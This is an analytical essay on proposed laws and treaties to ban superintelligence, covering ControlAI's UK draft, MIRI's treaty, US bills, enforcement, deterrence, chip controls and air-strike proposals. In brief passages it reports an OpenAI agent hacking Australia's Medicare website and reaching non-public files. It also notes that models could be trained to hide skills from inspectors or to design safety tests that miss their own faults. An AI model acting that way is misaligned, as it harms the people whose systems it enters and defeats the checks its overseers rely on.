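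Leahy and Alfour's argument is in tension with parts of ControlAI's draft. They say a country should ban superintelligence even if others don't, but should not give up its precursors alone, because these have military and economic value. The British draft follows this approach for computing power, which it would register but not limit. But it would make it a crime in Britain to deliberately improve an AI system's hacking skills, whatever China or the United States did.

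### Orders to stop using equipment

The British government would learn from registers who had computing power, and two further powers in ControlAI's draft would let it intervene. Under section 26, the home secretary could send a person or company a suspension notice ordering them to end an activity or stop using specified systems, equipment or chips. The home secretary would have to reasonably believe that the recipient had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

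An emergency direction under section 29 would not require a past or expected breach of the law. The home secretary would only need to reasonably believe that a precursor skill in the recipient's AI system was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary to prevent or reduce that risk. A London engineer whose coding model had learned to break into networks could receive one even after following every official precaution. Disobeying either kind of order without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison.

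Oddly, the draft protects people who have done nothing wrong better than people the home secretary merely suspects. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, though the home secretary can renew it repeatedly after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. The home secretary must also consider whether a milder measure would work. A suspension notice has no maximum length, and the home secretary does not have to consider milder measures. A minister who could use either power might therefore prefer to claim that a developer was likely to break the law and issue a suspension notice.

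Neither power requires a judge's approval, and the draft creates no right of appeal. A developer could ask the High Court for judicial review, but the judge would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the system was dangerous. British courts are also reluctant to question ministers' judgments on national security. A start-up with enough money for six months might go bankrupt before it won its case, and the draft offers no compensation.

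ControlAI can reasonably argue that ministers need to act quickly, because a system that is breaking into other people's computers may do great damage before a court can hear expert evidence. The need for speed justifies an order that takes effect immediately, but it is not a reason to prevent a judge from reviewing the order the following week.

### When courts ban people from computers

Courts already restrict some people's use of computers, usually after a conviction. American federal judges set conditions for offenders on probation or on supervised release after prison. These conditions may restrict liberty only as far as reasonably necessary for purposes such as deterring crime and protecting the public. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred the hacker Kevin Mitnick from accessing computers without his probation officer's permission.

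Appeals courts have since struck down many broad bans. In *United States v. Peterson* (2001), the defendant was on probation for bank larceny and had an earlier conviction for incest. The court rejected severe limits on his computer and internet use, and remarked that the possibility of telephone fraud would not justify banning someone from telephones. In *United States v. Holena* (2018), the defendant had used the internet to try to entice a child into sex, but the court still threw out a lifetime ban on using computers or the internet without permission because it restricted him more than necessary.

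*Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) concerned people who had finished their sentences. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. Lester Packingham broke this law by posting on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it cut people off from too much lawful speech, but said states could pass narrower laws, for example against contacting children online.

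These cases suggest that an American court would reject a total computer ban for an AI developer but might accept a limit on the use of specialised chips. Someone barred from using 1,000 H100s could still read the news, apply for jobs and write to their senator. A total ban would add little safety beyond a limit on chips, since nobody can train a frontier model on a laptop alone. A developer could use a laptop to control rented chips, but a court could forbid renting them.

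Britain has serious crime prevention orders, which can restrict a person's work, property and communications for up to five years. Breaching one is punishable by up to five years in prison. A judge can impose an order after a conviction, but the High Court can also impose one without a conviction. To do so, it must find, on the balance of probabilities, that the person has been involved in serious crime, and have reasonable grounds to believe that the order would protect the public. If ControlAI's draft became law, developing superintelligence would almost certainly count as serious crime. The High Court could then limit a developer's access to chips without a criminal trial, though the developer could contest the evidence and appeal.

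Emergency directions are harder to defend, because the recipient may not have been involved in any crime. The best argument for them is an analogy with quarantine. A state may isolate someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, in order to protect other people. But quarantine is justified only while the danger lasts. In England, a magistrate has to approve compulsory isolation, for no more than 28 days at a time. By this reasoning, the home secretary could justly order a company to stop a training run if tests showed that the system was becoming dangerous. It would be unjust to ban an engineer from using computers merely because they had the skill to build such a system.

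British terrorism law combines speed with a judge's scrutiny. Under the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, the home secretary can restrict a suspected terrorist's electronic devices without a conviction, but must still allow the suspect a landline, a computer with internet access and a basic mobile phone. The home secretary normally needs a court's permission first. In an urgent case the measures can start at once, but the home secretary must refer them to the court immediately, and the court must begin considering them within seven days. ControlAI could add the same court review to its emergency directions without delaying them.

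## Banning research and publication

Better training methods make any fixed limit on chips less effective, so some advocates would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues add that an approach unlike today's, such as one modelled more closely on the brain, might need so little computing power that a limit on chips would hardly matter. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here.

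In 1940, Leo Szilard and other physicists who feared a German atomic bomb began withholding their own papers. Probably the most important of these reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher (2025) recount this in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American law would treat restrictions on AI research. The episode suggests that withholding one result can delay a rival. But Szilard's group wanted to keep the result from an enemy while their own side continued its work, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop everyone, possibly for decades.

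### What the draft treaty forbids

The treaty would restrict research only if it materially advanced AI towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. It names four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or let developers train it with far less computation
- ways of spreading training over unmonitored sites or evading the limits on its size
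- better manufacturing of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would stay legal. It is hard to tell in advance which research belongs in this category. Today's language models rely on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. An official reviewing their proposal beforehand might well have classed it as an application.

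Under a proposed treaty, an international Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under monitoring but would have to stop "prohibited" research. Governments could not fund prohibited research or allow anyone to teach or publish it. A lecturer could probably still teach from existing textbooks, because the treaty restricts new improvements.

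In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could move these boundaries immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China. Quick changes suit a fast-moving field but not criminal law, since scientists need to know whether an experiment is legal before they start it. Either government could also use its veto to keep harmless research illegal for its own commercial reasons.

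American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, with someone from the researcher's own government present, and could monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, so keeping track of everyone with relevant skills would be a much larger job.

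Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe, and note that disclosing nuclear secrets was punishable by prison under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also describe a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 and kept former Soviet weapons scientists in paid civilian work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but a government that bans their profession still has good reason to offer them other work.

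### Automated AI research in the UK draft

ControlAI's draft would leave most AI research legal but ban automated AI research and development. Section 6 requires the home secretary to list it as a precursor to superintelligence. Section 14 makes intentionally engaging in it a crime, and section 18 applies the same penalties as for building superintelligence, up to life in prison. The worry is that thousands of copies of AI systems able to improve AI could work day and night, and progress might then become too fast for anyone to control.

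The offence depends on whether the AI system acts with "material autonomy". Under section 6(3), it does so if both of these conditions hold:

1. The system determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved these in advance of each material stage.

Suppose a researcher wants a small model to summarise tenancy agreements more accurately. She tells a group of AI agents to improve it and goes home. Overnight, the agents test 25 changes to the training method and keep three. The agents chose the methods, so they meet the first condition. The researcher approved the goal, but nobody approved the methods before the agents used them, so they probably meet the second condition too.

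She could avoid this by approving a list of 40 experiments before leaving and telling the agents to run exactly those. If the agents used the first results to design new experiments, she would probably have to approve those too. The agents would then have to contact her during the night or leave the chips idle until she came back. The draft does not define a "material stage", so she could argue that the whole night was one stage and that she had approved a general plan for it.

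Her better defence is that a precursor of this kind must make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, and a tool for reading tenancy agreements would not. A prosecutor would reply that ControlAI lists all automated AI research, with no exception for small or specialised models, and that agents able to improve one model's training can often improve another's. The case could go either way. An exemption for specialised applications, like the one in the draft treaty, would make her position much clearer.

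The test is also easy to evade. ControlAI's definitions of precursor skills such as hacking disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its test for automated research omits those words. A company could therefore pay someone to click "approve" on 40 proposals a minute without reading them, and argue that a person had approved every stage. Adding the words would help, though courts would then have to decide how carefully a supervisor must read each proposal.

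Large AI companies already do work that might fail the test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figures are rough. A system that leads a project almost certainly influences its methods. Whether the work would be illegal under ControlAI's draft depends on when the supervision takes place. Claude is acting with material autonomy if it chooses the method and a person checks the results afterwards, but not if a person approves the plan before each stage.

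OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said people still set its research priorities. This means people choose the objectives but not necessarily the methods, so the work could still be illegal under ControlAI's draft if OpenAI did it in the UK. The draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place there. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's research probably falls outside it, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

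### The proposal to jail people for publishing weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), Gladstone AI's report for the US State Department, proposed restricting such releases. Work on the report began in October 2022 and involved conversations with more than 200 people, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

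The proposal became known through press accounts. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, which relies on TIME's reporting, describes a report's recommendation to ban publishing the weights of advanced models, "with violations potentially punishable by jail time". The report's executive summary does not mention jail. It recommends "a criminal and civil liability regime" that could determine who is to blame for AI accidents and for the use of AI as a weapon. The summary does not define an offence or specify a sentence, so jail was one penalty that Congress might have chosen.

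The report's example of a legal threshold was slightly more computation than developers had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. After Mowshowitz (2024) called the thresholds too strict in *On the Gladstone Report*, someone writing on behalf of the report replied that all its numbers were only illustrations. A ban based on this threshold would not have stopped DeepSeek and OpenAI from publishing the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in 2025, although both models are better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and coding. Scher and colleagues estimate that these models took 4–5 × 10^24 operations to train, about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4.

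The US government did not follow the recommendation. The report carried a notice that its views were not those of the State Department. In July 2024 NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, published a separate study that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the publication of model weights, but left open the option of restricting future models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged companies to publish weights.

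### Would free speech protect a paper?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it hard for the government to ban a scientific paper. American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing. Mark and Scher expect courts to consider any scheme for classifying AI research as secret to be a prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

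In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the US government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to temporarily block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out. The judge blocked the article partly because wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article, so no appeals court ever decided whether the order was constitutional.

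Supporters of a research ban can cite the judge's reasoning, but a temporary order from a trial court does not bind other courts. A paper on training methods would also be harder to suppress than Morland's article. Extinction would be irreparable, but the threat from a single paper is rarely direct or immediate, because someone would still have to obtain the chips, build the system and lose control of it.

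Congress could instead punish authors after they publish, which would not be a prior restraint. Courts would still demand a very strong reason for jailing someone over the content of a scientific paper. A trial might also spread the dangerous method, since prosecutors would have to explain why it was dangerous. Mark and Scher say that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks of classified information for this reason. A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacles, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

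### Source code and weights

Courts have given computer code less protection than papers. American export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers exchange ideas in source code and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

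*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent, although another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment covers source code. Courts can still block the publication of some programs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was partly speech but thought the order targeted what the program did. A court could use the same reasoning to stop someone from posting code that trains dangerous AI.

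Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and say the court in *Bernstein* refused to protect it, but the court left that question open. Their conclusion still seems right. Some scientists study weights to learn how a model works, but biologists also study viruses, and few people would call mailing a virus to a stranger a form of speech.

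Britain has more freedom to restrict all three. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British court order that stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It ruled that the order was justified initially but violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer secret. A British ban on publishing a dangerous method or a set of weights might therefore be lawful until someone published it abroad.

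ControlAI's draft does not expressly ban publication. It mentions Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights only in its definition of manipulation by AI, which excludes persuading people to express themselves in ways that the article protects. But a scientist who published a better way to train hacking agents might be accused of doing work designed to improve a precursor skill, which is part of the main offence. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British judges to read laws compatibly with the Convention where they can, so they would probably interpret the offence narrowly in such a case.

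Advocates of a ban can reply that building a dangerous system is conduct, not speech, because someone who trains a model is operating a machine, even if they do it by typing. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing a company to make it join an illegal trade restriction. The Court said that illegal conduct is not protected merely because people carry it out partly through language. This argument answers the free-speech objection to most of the offences in the British draft, including automated research, but does not justify the treaty's ban on teaching and publishing.

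The best American precedent for banning teaching is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on training designated foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations, but stressed that people could still speak and write independently of those groups. By analogy, Congress could probably stop an expert from coaching a secret superintelligence project, but would struggle to stop them from giving a public lecture.

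### The effect on safety research

Critics of research bans point out that they could also stop work that makes AI safer, because the same discovery often makes AI both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also turned erratic text generators into useful products such as ChatGPT. Under the treaty, officials might well have prohibited it as a method that makes general-purpose AI much more capable.

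The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training, even for models above 10^24 operations, unless the United States or China objected. The article on restricted research has no similar exemption. Safety researchers could still do a great deal, because most attempts to understand existing models or test them for deception would not make AI more capable. They could also keep using models that companies had trained before the treaty.

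The British draft's offence of automated research has no exemption for safety either, and its definition expressly includes inventing ways to evaluate AI. Operators could therefore go to prison if their agents designed their own tests for deception. Their research records, including any useful safety findings, could then be destroyed under the draft's forfeiture rules.

Some AI companies are relying on automated safety research, hoping that AI will work out how to control its more powerful successors. OpenAI set up a team for this, which it later disbanded, and Anthropic has one. Scher and colleagues call this an "irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. ControlAI's draft would still allow agents to do such research if a person approved each stage in advance. That would slow the work, but the delay seems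 reasonable, because a system that designs safety tests without supervision could design tests that miss its own faults.

A more serious problem is how the treaty would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have spent years solving problems of this kind. But Scher and colleagues also expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build, so researchers could hardly show that they had solved them.

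Scher and colleagues expect those harder problems to arise in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, that is a reason to learn as much as possible from weaker models first. They also suggest that a cautious, internationally monitored project could eventually develop more advanced AI. The ban would give scientists time to study weaker models, but if those models can't teach them most of what they need, the project would have to start before anyone could be confident that it was safe.

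## Detecting violations, at home and abroad

A ban is ineffective against a developer who can break it unnoticed. The chance of detection depends mainly on how much equipment the work needs and how many people know about it.

### Electricity, chips and people

Frontier training is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips consume about 130 megawatts. Repeating the training of Grok 4 in three months would take about 160,000 of these chips running at 40% of their top speed, and they would draw more than 200 megawatts. Only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, so investigators would have a fairly short list of sites to check.

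An undeclared data centre would still give off heat, which infrared cameras on satellites can detect, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may lead to a hidden buyer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could look for hidden rooms by checking data centres against their declared designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants.

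A government is harder to catch than a company. It could put a data centre underground or underwater and power it with a dedicated nuclear reactor. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts. Foreign analysts might notice the digging, but they could not always tell a data centre from another kind of bunker.

Small projects leave almost no physical trace. The 16 H100s that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored use about as much power as three home car chargers. Even a run of 10^24 operations, the treaty's absolute limit, needs only 80 chips working for a year, and they would use less electricity than a large supermarket. Someone who works out a better training method on paper uses no electricity. Scher and colleagues would therefore look for the results of forbidden research in the code of training runs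 large enough to need approval. These runs could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. This would not catch a group that never asked for approval.

The people most likely to expose a large project are those who work on it. If each employee has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is over 99% with 500 employees and about 10% with ten. These figures hold only if employees decide independently, but secretive organisations choose and isolate their staff to prevent leaks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

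That treaty had no inspectors. Scher and colleagues want "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, an idea they take from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Such inspections might not happen under the draft AI treaty either, because a council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve them by consensus. Either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, though the other could still spy on it.

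### Inspectors and informants in the UK draft

Challenge inspections would be much easier to arrange inside Britain. Under section 25 of ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could send inspectors to a registered supplier of computing power without suspecting it of an offence, and apparently also to developers who have to follow the official precautions. The home secretary could send inspectors to anyone else if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that person of having committed one of the main offences or being about to. No judge would have to approve the visit.

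Once inside, inspectors could copy records, demand explanations and operate the AI system themselves. They could also forbid the company from watching their tests or keeping the detailed results. This secrecy makes sense, because a company that knew the test could train its model to hide a skill. But a developer accused based on a secret test would struggle to dispute the result, and the draft does not provide for an independent expert to repeat the test.

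Inspectors could not enter premises used wholly or mainly as a private home, even if an engineer there was controlling thousands of rented chips. They could, however, visit the data centre that housed the chips, and police who suspected a crime this serious could ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the home.

The power to demand explanations could conflict with the right to a fair trial. Anyone who refused to explain without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years, and the draft lets prosecutors use what inspectors learn. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had denied a fair trial to Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, by using answers that inspectors had legally forced him to give. A British judge might therefore refuse to let a jury hear an engineer's most incriminating answers.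 ControlAI could avoid the problem by limiting how prosecutors can use such answers at trial.

Section 24 would require the home secretary to set up secure, anonymous channels for whistle-blowers to contact the police or another law enforcement body, and to make it a crime to retaliate against people who use them. Informants who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would receive immunity, but only from prosecution "under this Part". That is Part 4 of the draft, on enforcement, while the offences of building superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3, so the immunity may not cover them. A court might read it more broadly to fit its obvious purpose, but an employee deciding whether to call the police needs to know beforehand whether they are protected. Changing "Part" to "Act" would solve this.

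The US bill relies more on companies' own disclosures. Companies would submit plans to the new department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage. Officials would learn a lot about companies that obey these rules and much less about a company with a secret project. A separate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would help expose secret projects by protecting whistleblowers. Employees punished for reporting AI security problems or violations could complain to the Labor Department or, if it did not act, sue in federal court, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They could win their jobs back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive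 these rights.

### Would companies hide their accidents?

A company that reports an accident helps others avoid a similar one, but the threat of prison gives its managers a reason to keep quiet. Even without that threat, reports can come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Global News reported that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. The company may not have known about the break-in for much of that time. If ControlAI's draft had applied, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider that the email might help prove a crime punishable by life in prison.

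Managers might also decide not to look for problems. Under the draft, a test showing that a model has become much better at hacking creates a presumption of substantial risk. A company that never ran the test would have no such result. ControlAI partly anticipates this by requiring precautions and telling courts to consider any failure to act on warnings. But if nobody wrote a warning down, prosecutors would struggle to prove that managers had ignored it.

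Section 23 of the draft is meant to address this problem by protecting people who report accidents. American aviation has had a similar scheme since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents, so it works mainly for near misses. ControlAI's scheme would have to cover much more serious events, because the reported accident may itself be a crime under the draft.

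Limiting the protection to those who took the prescribed precautions is reasonable, but it leaves the most careless companies with the strongest reason to hide their accidents, which are the ones the government most needs to hear about. The home secretary could reduce this problem by promising that prosecutors would not use the report itself as evidence, though they could still build a case from other sources.

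For deliberate crimes, section 23 offers reduced liability to people who inform on others before they come under investigation themselves. American competition law is more generous. Since 1993, the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation starts has escaped prosecution, along with executives who cooperate. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The policy works because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. Two companies running a secret AI project together would have the same fear, but colleagues inside one company might trust each other more. Promising full immunity to the first to come forward would do more to break that trust than an unspecified reduction in liability.

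### Does the length of the sentence matter?

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed decades of research on punishment in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found consistent evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, but little evidence that making an already long sentence longer deters much more. A 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both average one year, but Nagin's findings suggest that the second should deter more people.

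Later research mostly supports this. In Florida, the expected sentence for a crime rises sharply on an offender's 18th birthday, yet David Lee and Justin McCrary found in 2017 that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. In 2021 Damon Petrich and colleagues combined 116 studies and found that people sent to prison were no less likely to reoffend than people given other sentences. Some evidence conflicts with these findings. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that the law cut felony arrests in this group by 17–20%.

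Most of these studies are about burglary, drugs and violence, often by young men acting on impulse. An AI researcher who joins a forbidden project has months to think about it and a valuable career to lose, so the threat of a long sentence might be a stronger deterrent. Research on corporate crime is more relevant. A 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little effect from legal penalties alone. Regular inspections seemed to work better, especially when combined with other measures.

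Researchers who think they are saving lives are especially hard to deter. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos to protect children from HIV, although Chinese rules forbade it, and investigators said he had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans, but none made them public. The work became public in November 2018, when a journalist discovered his trial documents and He Jiankui announced the birth of twins in online videos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. He was easy to catch because he wanted credit for the work. Someone who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases could wait to claim credit until the system was finished, and the threat of a trial in two years would do little to deter them if they expected to finish in one.

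But a believer cannot build a frontier model alone. They need investors, technicians and a cloud company, few of whom share the belief strongly enough to risk prison for it. A cloud company's compliance officer gains almost nothing from a customer's superintelligence, so even a short prison sentence is a good reason to refuse the customer. Chief executives are even easier to deter, because everyone knows who they are and their companies cannot hide tens of billions of dollars of spending on chips. If they were almost certain to be caught, two years in prison would probably deter most of them. The evidence on deterrence therefore supports ControlAI's inspections more than its life sentences.

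### Moving the work abroad

A company might avoid the British law by leaving the country. Under section 38, ControlAI's draft applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind would still be covered if it trained its models in American data centres while its researchers designed them in London, but not if it moved the researchers too. British law already makes it a crime for a British citizen to make chemical weapons anywhere in the world. ControlAI could have copied that rule, but it would not cover DeepMind's many foreign employees once they had left the country.

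If the researchers carried on in California, Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue and the world would be hardly any safer. ControlAI replies that the law is also meant to start negotiations. The home secretary would have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year. But that duty cannot make other governments sign an agreement, so the relocation objection would remain correct until enough of them did.

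In the United States, the objection is that a ban would give China the lead. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, they estimate the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to match today's most advanced systems, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

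Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That is false if nobody can control it, since everyone would then lose. The race argument is stronger if American developers would take more care than Chinese ones. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction if an American company builds it and 20% if a Chinese company does. An American withdrawal then reduces the risk only if the chance that China goes ahead anyway is below 50%. Both percentages are invented to illustrate what someone has to believe for the race argument to work. Slowing down would still have some value if safety researchers could use the extra months.

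Casar responded to people who reject a pause without an international agreement by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what would happen in China. His bill deals with that better, because it would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also wants an enforceable deal with China but declined to endorse the ban.

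None of the three governments has proposed such a ban. In the same UN speech, Trump said the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington later that week, his administration announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it an AI dialogue. In 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and its regulators published a safety framework that lists loss of human control among the dangers. Neither commits China to stop building anything or to admit foreign inspectors. The British government wants the G20 to agree on human control and independent checks, without a ban.

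### Controlling the supply of chips

Export controls could slow a country that refused to join. The US bill would use them to prevent the development of superintelligence abroad, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Such controls are promising because few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

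Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward to include in a treaty with China. But Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, even though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could admit chip inspectors in a similar way.

Existing export controls fail to stop large-scale chip smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many chips could repeat Grok 4's training in under four months if they all matched the H100 and ran in one place, but they are spread among many buyers and some are slower. A ban that depends on keeping chips out of a country would need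 far better tracking than today's, and the US government would also have to stop approving chip sales to China.

### Air strikes on data centres

Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March 2023 called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

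Many readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He had also distinguished the lawful force of states from violence by individuals. He admitted that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it had never signed would be extraordinary, and he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

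The obvious objection to such a strike is that it could start a nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Suppose a strike would certainly remove a 10% risk of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths. It would save lives on average only if its chance of causing such a war was below 16%. With the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% extinction risk, that chance would have to be below about 0.6%. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people, so on his view a strike would be justified even if it were certain to cause the war. This follows from his premise about superintelligence, which most opponents of the strikes reject.

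He argues that announcing the policy in advance would make war less likely, because a country that knew its data centre would be bombed might not build it. But the threat would have to be believable, and a government that had made it publicly would find it hard to back down if the intelligence proved doubtful. Analysts cannot always distinguish a data centre from other underground construction, so they might recommend bombing the wrong site.

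A strike might also achieve little. Yudkowsky cites Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret weapons programme. A government that lost a data centre could likewise put the next one deep underground. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak attack.

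None of the 2026 bills includes a threat of air strikes. ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to plan for a superintelligence being built abroad, including how the armed forces would respond, and to rehearse the plans every six months. It gives ministers no new power to attack another country. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further, letting members escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting a project.

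### Watching chips or watching everyone

Inspections and air strikes are only useful against projects large enough to find. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if a few people with ordinary equipment could cause a catastrophe. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and among billions of people somebody would use one.

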